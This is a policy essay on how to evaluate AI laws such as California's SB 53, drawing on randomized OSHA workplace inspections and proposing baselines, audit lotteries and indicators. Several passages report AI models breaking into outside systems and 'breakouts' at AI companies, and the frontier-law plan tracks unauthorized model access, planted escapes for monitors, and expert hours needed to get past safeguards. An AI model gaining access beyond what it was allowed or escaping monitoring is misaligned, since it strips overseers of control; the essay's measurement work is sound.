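In 2022, British officials could not say whether the NIS cybersecurity rules had reduced incidents, because nobody had counted incidents before the rules began in 2018 and no statistical method could recover the missing data. An evaluator of an AI law can avoid this problem by making a few decisions before the law takes effect. The best model comes from workplace safety, where officials chose some sites for inspection at random.

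### Learning from random inspections

Safety inspectors usually go where someone has been hurt or a worker has complained. Injuries tend to return to more ordinary levels after an unusually bad year, so they would often fall at inspected sites even if inspections had no effect. Inspected sites also tend to be more dangerous than others, which can make inspections look harmful. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected sites can therefore be highly inaccurate, even with statistical matching.

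California's workplace safety agency chose some sites for inspection by lottery. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these sites with 409 similar ones that were not inspected. Injuries at the inspected sites fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison sites, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The study found no evidence that inspections reduced jobs or sales or put firms out of business.

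The published confidence intervals seem to be in logarithms, since their midpoints convert to exactly these percentages. As percentages, they run from 2 to 16 percent for injuries and from 8 to 40 percent for costs. The injury data came from workers' compensation claims, which go to insurers rather than to the inspectors.

Levine (2012) told Congress that the team had analysed the data the way scientists analyse a clinical trial. But the Department of Labor's review of the study, also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the evidence only "moderate". The researchers did not have the list of firms from which the agency had randomly selected some for inspection. They had to build a comparison group from uninspected firms in the same industry and region, and some of those firms may have been selected but never inspected.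 With a saved copy of the list, the researchers could have run a true experiment.

A later study did have the lists of workplaces with high injury rates that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to draw up each year. When a local office could not inspect all the workplaces listed, software picked at random as many as the office could inspect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent. The sample covered 6,977 cases in which the software assigned a workplace to inspection and 9,164 in which it did not.

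Inspectors did not follow the lottery perfectly. Four years later, they had visited 78 percent of the assigned workplaces and 28 percent of the others. Comparing visited with unvisited workplaces would bring the selection problem back, so researchers compare all the assigned workplaces with all the others, whether or not they were visited. If each inspection prevents 2 injuries, the assigned group averages 1.56 fewer injuries per workplace than it would have had without inspections, and the other group averages 0.56 fewer, a difference of 1. Dividing that difference by 0.5, the gap in inspection rates, gives the 2 injuries prevented per inspection.

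A lottery can send inspectors to places where they do less good. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would help most. But they needed the clean data from the lottery to identify those workplaces. OSHA also gave up little with its compromise, since it randomised only among dangerous workplaces, and only when it could not inspect them all.

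### Six steps in order

The first step is to commit publicly to the outcomes and the analysis. Johnson and colleagues posted their plan and computer code in July 2015. To keep the real result from influencing their choice of equation, they hid from themselves which workplaces OSHA had assigned for inspection. They then generated 500 random assignments and looked for the equation that most reliably found no effect of these simulated inspections. A public plan can still change, and the team later lengthened the study window from three years to four on each side of the inspection and posted an updated plan in January 2016. For an AI law, the plan should also state the smallest effect worth having and what result would count as failure.

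Next, the evaluator collects data from before the law takes effect. The evaluator can use the time between signing and the start date without making anyone less safe. California's SB 53 left about three months, New York's amended RAISE Act left nine, and the audit duty in Illinois leaves almost eighteen. Companies may begin to comply as soon as they expect a law to pass, so measurements should start as early as possible. The evaluator needs several measurements to identify a trend.

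Definitions then have to stay the same, or the evaluator has to count incidents under both the old and new ones. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Updates make sense when the technology changes this fast, but they can distort comparisons over time. Suppose five developers report 10 incidents, and a new definition adds three developers with 6 incidents. The total rises by 60 percent although nothing has changed at any company. Publishing a separate figure for the original five would prevent the confusion.

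Data collection also has to continue long enough to measure later outcomes. OSHA's injury survey ended in 2011, so Johnson and colleagues had no later injury data for 25 percent of the cases on the 2008 to 2010 lists, compared with 11 percent for earlier lists.

The fourth step is to secure researchers' access while legislators are still writing the law. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but provides no way for outside researchers to get them. It also requires developers that redact a published safety document to keep the unredacted version for five years. Those versions would be very useful to an evaluator with a right to see them. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to protect trade secrets, such as letting a few members of an audit team read sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

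Fifth, if a regulator cannot inspect every company at once, it can choose the order by lottery. Suppose a chatbot law covers 200 companies and the state can inspect 50 each quarter. After the first quarter, an evaluator can compare the 50 inspected companies with the 150 still waiting. Every company still gets an inspection within a year. The regulator must save the full list and the result of the draw, including any companies its inspectors never reached.

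The last step is to publish whatever the study finds. Johnson and colleagues had planned to study the effect of inspections on businesses too, but left this out of the 2023 paper. Readers know about this omission only because the plan was public. The team has also posted its code and the data it can share. An evaluator of an AI law should commit to a publication date in advance, and companies should be able to redact secrets but not block the findings.

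### Whether regulators could audit AI companies at random

Randomly choosing which whole companies to regulate would teach little about a frontier law, because there are so few of them. KQED mentions a nonprofit that rates nine leading AI companies, which is more than the state laws are likely to cover. Suppose a regulator audits four of the nine, chosen at random, and then ranks all nine by safety. The audited companies could take 126 different sets of places, and in a standard test of rankings only the four most favourable sets would be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. First, second, fourth and fifth place would be significant, but not if the fifth-place company came sixth instead.

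It would also be hard to defend leaving a leading developer unaudited for years for the sake of an experiment. A more practical lottery would decide which parts of each company the auditors examine most closely. Suppose a law covers six developers, and each has safeguards in four areas: biological misuse, cyber misuse, loss of control and theft of model weights. Every six months, auditors randomly pick two areas at each developer to check thoroughly. Testers who do not know which areas were picked then stage attacks in all 24 areas and measure how often the attacks succeed.

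If the change in the success rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across areas, comparing the 12 checked areas with the 12 others gives a standard error of about 4 points. The minimum detectable effect is about 11 points, and a second round with a new draw would reduce it to about 8. These figures assume that the areas are independent, which is optimistic because areas at the same company share managers and staff. Checking one area may also lead the company to improve the others, which would make the measured effect too small. The study would measure the effect of a close audit, not of the whole law.

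Random selection is useful even without a comparison group. If an auditor checks 20 of the 100 commitments in a developer's framework at random and finds 3 broken, that suggests about 15 are broken in total, though with a wide margin of error. If the developer chooses the 20, the auditor might find none broken because the developer can leave out the ones it has broken.

The OSHA model is much better suited to laws that cover many businesses. New York City could randomly choose which employers' hiring tools to examine first, and a state could do the same with chatbot companies.

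California is still deciding how its audits will work. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to new laws on certifying independent verification organisations and regulating AI auditors. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, and the state must set criteria for the verification organisations by 1 May 2027 (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Voluntary audits will probably attract the developers that expect to do well. In November the Governor released recommendations for mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. If legislators adopt these recommendations, they could add random selection in the same bill.

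### What the existing laws will provide

| Source of data | What an evaluator could learn | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| California's yearly incident summary, from January 2027 | Whether reports of the most serious incidents are rising or falling | A count from before the law; most near misses; how much people used the models |
| Frameworks and model reports published in California, since January 2026 | When a developer changes its safety commitments, and the reason it gives | Whether staff followed the commitments |
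| New York's incident reports, from January 2027 | How often and how quickly developers report, though only officials will see individual reports | A baseline; public summaries before 2028 |
| Illinois's yearly audits, from 2028 | Whether large developers follow their own frameworks | An audit from before the duty began; whether following the framework makes models safer |
| The EU AI Act's scheduled reviews, from 2028 | How regulators are enforcing the Act | An estimate of harm without the Act |

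A state official confirmed in August that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face fell below California's reporting threshold, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. The first summary will therefore probably leave out all of these incidents.

The published frameworks may be more useful than the summary. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An evaluator who archives every version will have a dated record of which commitments developers tightened or removed.

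Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its framework required for systems with high cybersecurity risk. Settling such a dispute requires evidence of what the company did internally, which an audit could provide. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required an audit every year, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law does not.

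Illinois's audits will come closest to measuring company practice, but the first one alone cannot show whether practice has changed. If auditors find in 2028 that a developer keeps 80 percent of its commitments, it might have kept 80 percent before the law too. A trial audit in 2027, using the 2028 criteria, would provide a baseline. Developers would have to agree to it, so a regulator might offer to keep individual results confidential.

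The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to review parts of the law by August 2028 and to report on all of it by August 2029 and every four years after that. The report must cover matters such as regulators' resources, penalties and technical standards, but it doesn't have to estimate how much harm the Act prevented. The rules on new general-purpose models began in August 2025, so it is too late to collect a baseline for them. The rules on high-risk uses will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the Commission could still collect a baseline for those by measuring, for example, how often hiring software in Europe treats equally qualified applicants differently.

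SB 53 has no equivalent review. The Department of Technology reports each year on whom the law should cover, but no one is required to assess whether the law works.

### A plan for a companion chatbot law

Suppose a state law on companion chatbots takes effect on 1 July 2027, and its main aim is to reduce self-harm among young people. The obvious outcome to measure is the number of self-harm cases that hospitals treat in this age group. Suppose there are 10,000 cases a year, chatbots contribute to 2 percent of them, and the law halves that number. The law would then prevent 100 cases a year, or 1 percent of the total.

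The study by Romanosky and colleagues could reliably detect a fall of 5.6 percent. An equally precise study would miss a 1 percent fall about 92 times in 100, and would need about 31 times as much data to detect it reliably. Even a law that prevented all 200 chatbot cases would lower the total by only 2 percent, which is still too little for such a study to detect reliably.

Studying only young people who use companion chatbots every day would help reveal the law's effect. If chatbots contributed to 20 percent of cases in that group, a law that halved those cases would lower the group's total by 10 percent. But the group is smaller, so chance would affect the results more. Hospitals also seldom record chatbot use, and if the law leads doctors to start asking about it, the number of recorded cases involving chatbots will rise even if the actual number doesn't.

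A better main outcome is the share of scripted conversations in which a chatbot refers a user who mentions suicidal thoughts to a crisis line and does not encourage self-harm. Researchers could test 20 chatbots every month from January to December 2027, running the same scripts from accounts in the state and in a similar state without such a law. The people who score the transcripts should not know which state or month each one comes from.

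For each chatbot, the evaluator subtracts the change in the other state from the change in the state with the law, then averages the 20 results. If the results have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error is about 3.4 points and the minimum detectable effect is a rise of about 9 points. More conversations per chatbot would not help much, because most of the variation comes from differences between companies. With 40 chatbots, the study could detect a rise of about 7 points.

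The plan also needs a control topic that the law doesn't mention, such as chest pain. If referrals to emergency services for chest pain rise as much as referrals to crisis lines, and only in the state with the law, something other than the suicide provisions may have caused both increases. If companies apply the law nationally, the evaluator would have to rely on the jump in both states in July, which is weaker evidence.

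Before July, the evaluator should publish a rule for interpreting the result. Suppose officials decide that a rise of less than 10 points would not justify the law's cost. The evaluator would call this part of the law a failure only if the whole confidence interval lay below 10 points. If the true effect were zero, a study of this size would have a better than 80 percent chance of finding that it had failed. Surveying young users in both states before and after July could help show whether the referrals make a difference.

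### A plan for a frontier law

An evaluator of a frontier AI law has no state unaffected by the law to use as a comparison, and cannot wait for disasters. The plan has to rely on a good baseline and several indicators that can be measured before a disaster occurs. Illinois's framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, so evaluators can use all of 2027 to collect baseline data.

| What to track | Measure from early 2027 | What would suggest that the law mattered |
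|---|---|---|
| Practices | Share of randomly chosen commitments that staff kept; a log of each release decision and the reasons for it | More commitments kept; delayed releases where the log names the legal duty as a reason |
| Safeguards | Hours that outside experts need to get past them, with older models retested whenever methods improve | A jump above the earlier trend, mainly in the dangers that the frameworks cover |
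| Precursors | Cases in which a model gained access to an outside system without permission, and who noticed first | Fewer cases per million hours of use, while monitors still find as many planted escapes |

The definition of a precursor should not depend on whether the model deceived anyone or whether anyone was hurt, so that it would include the 2026 break-ins that SB 53 did not cover. Each attack should count as one case, however many agents took part. The evaluator also has to search the 2027 records as thoroughly as the later ones. Otherwise, more thorough searching in later years will make behaviour appear to have worsened.

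Safeguard tests need several baseline measurements because companies were already improving their safeguards before the law. Suppose experts test each company's newest model every four months in 2027 and need 2, then 3, then 4.5 hours to get past its safeguards. The time grows by half between tests, so without the law we would expect about 6.75 hours in the spring of 2028. If the result is 6.75 hours, an evaluator who has only the last 2027 test would credit the law with a 50 percent improvement, while one who has all three would see that the earlier trend had continued. A result of 13 or 14 hours would be about twice what the trend predicts and would need an explanation.

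To test whether the law caused an improvement in safeguards, the evaluator can compare safeguards against dangers that the frameworks cover, such as help with biological weapons, with safeguards against everyday misuse that they do not cover, such as writing scam messages. If both improve equally, general advances in technology are the more likely cause.

The release log matters because the company records its reasons when it makes a decision, rather than years later. A company could still record self-serving reasons, so auditors should check entries against emails and test dates. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own measures rather than accept the company's, and that a finding should lapse when the assumptions behind it no longer hold. In this plan, a safeguard test result would expire when the developer substantially changed the model, and the testers would have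 to repeat the test.

The same measurements could serve as a baseline for evaluating California's November recommendations, which also include wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown. Moses notes that new Californian laws usually take effect the following January. If legislators pass a bill in 2027, a regulator that starts measuring now will have about a year of data before the law takes effect.

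### How much evidence should come before regulation

These plans assume that legislators have already decided to act. People who want evidence-based AI policy disagree about how much evidence legislators should have before they do. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, warns that passing a law too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

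Bommasani and colleagues favour targeted rules that weigh AI's benefits against its risks. They accept several kinds of evidence besides observed harm and recommend policies that generate more of it. They also warn that early choices are hard to undo, because later technology and policy build on them. An earlier article from 2024, with Bommasani as lead author, set a stricter test for "highly committal" policy, arguing that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard".

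In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell object to that test, arguing that the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger was destroyed on its tenth mission, after nine successful ones had helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. Companies also control much of the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to put dangers in writing, since the documents could help someone sue them, so the proof a legislature is waiting for may never be written down.

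Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that the less we know, the stronger the case for process rules such as requiring risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They list 15 such measures.

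Bommasani and colleagues could reply that they already support much of this list, since their 2025 report endorses incident reporting, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. They could add that process rules can also do harm, because a badly chosen computing threshold or reporting form can last for years and companies may build their safety work around it.

Casper and colleagues would probably answer that a poor process rule creates some unnecessary paperwork, a tiny burden compared with the risks the rule might reveal. They would also say that companies can use the demand for a high standard of evidence to delay any rule, as tobacco companies did.

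Casper and colleagues have the better argument on process rules, and little disagreement about those rules remains. SB 53 is mostly a process law, and both sides could support most of it. They still disagree about rules that would, for instance, forbid the release of a model that fails a safety test. Whether such rules are justified depends on how likely and how reversible the harm is, and neither side can settle that with current data.

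Both sides overlook that reporting duties produce evidence about risks without showing whether the rules are working. None of the 15 measures requires a baseline, a comparison group or random inspections. Legislators could fix much of this by starting reporting and researchers' access before binding safeguards. The period before the safeguards took effect would then provide a baseline for judging the period after.

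Delaying the safeguards allows losses they would have prevented. If the expected loss from disasters is $200 million a year and the safeguards would halve it, each month of delay adds about $8 million in expected losses, and a full year adds $100 million. When that much is at stake, legislators should start the safeguards as soon as companies can comply, and the evaluator should make do with whatever baseline it can collect between the signing and the start date.
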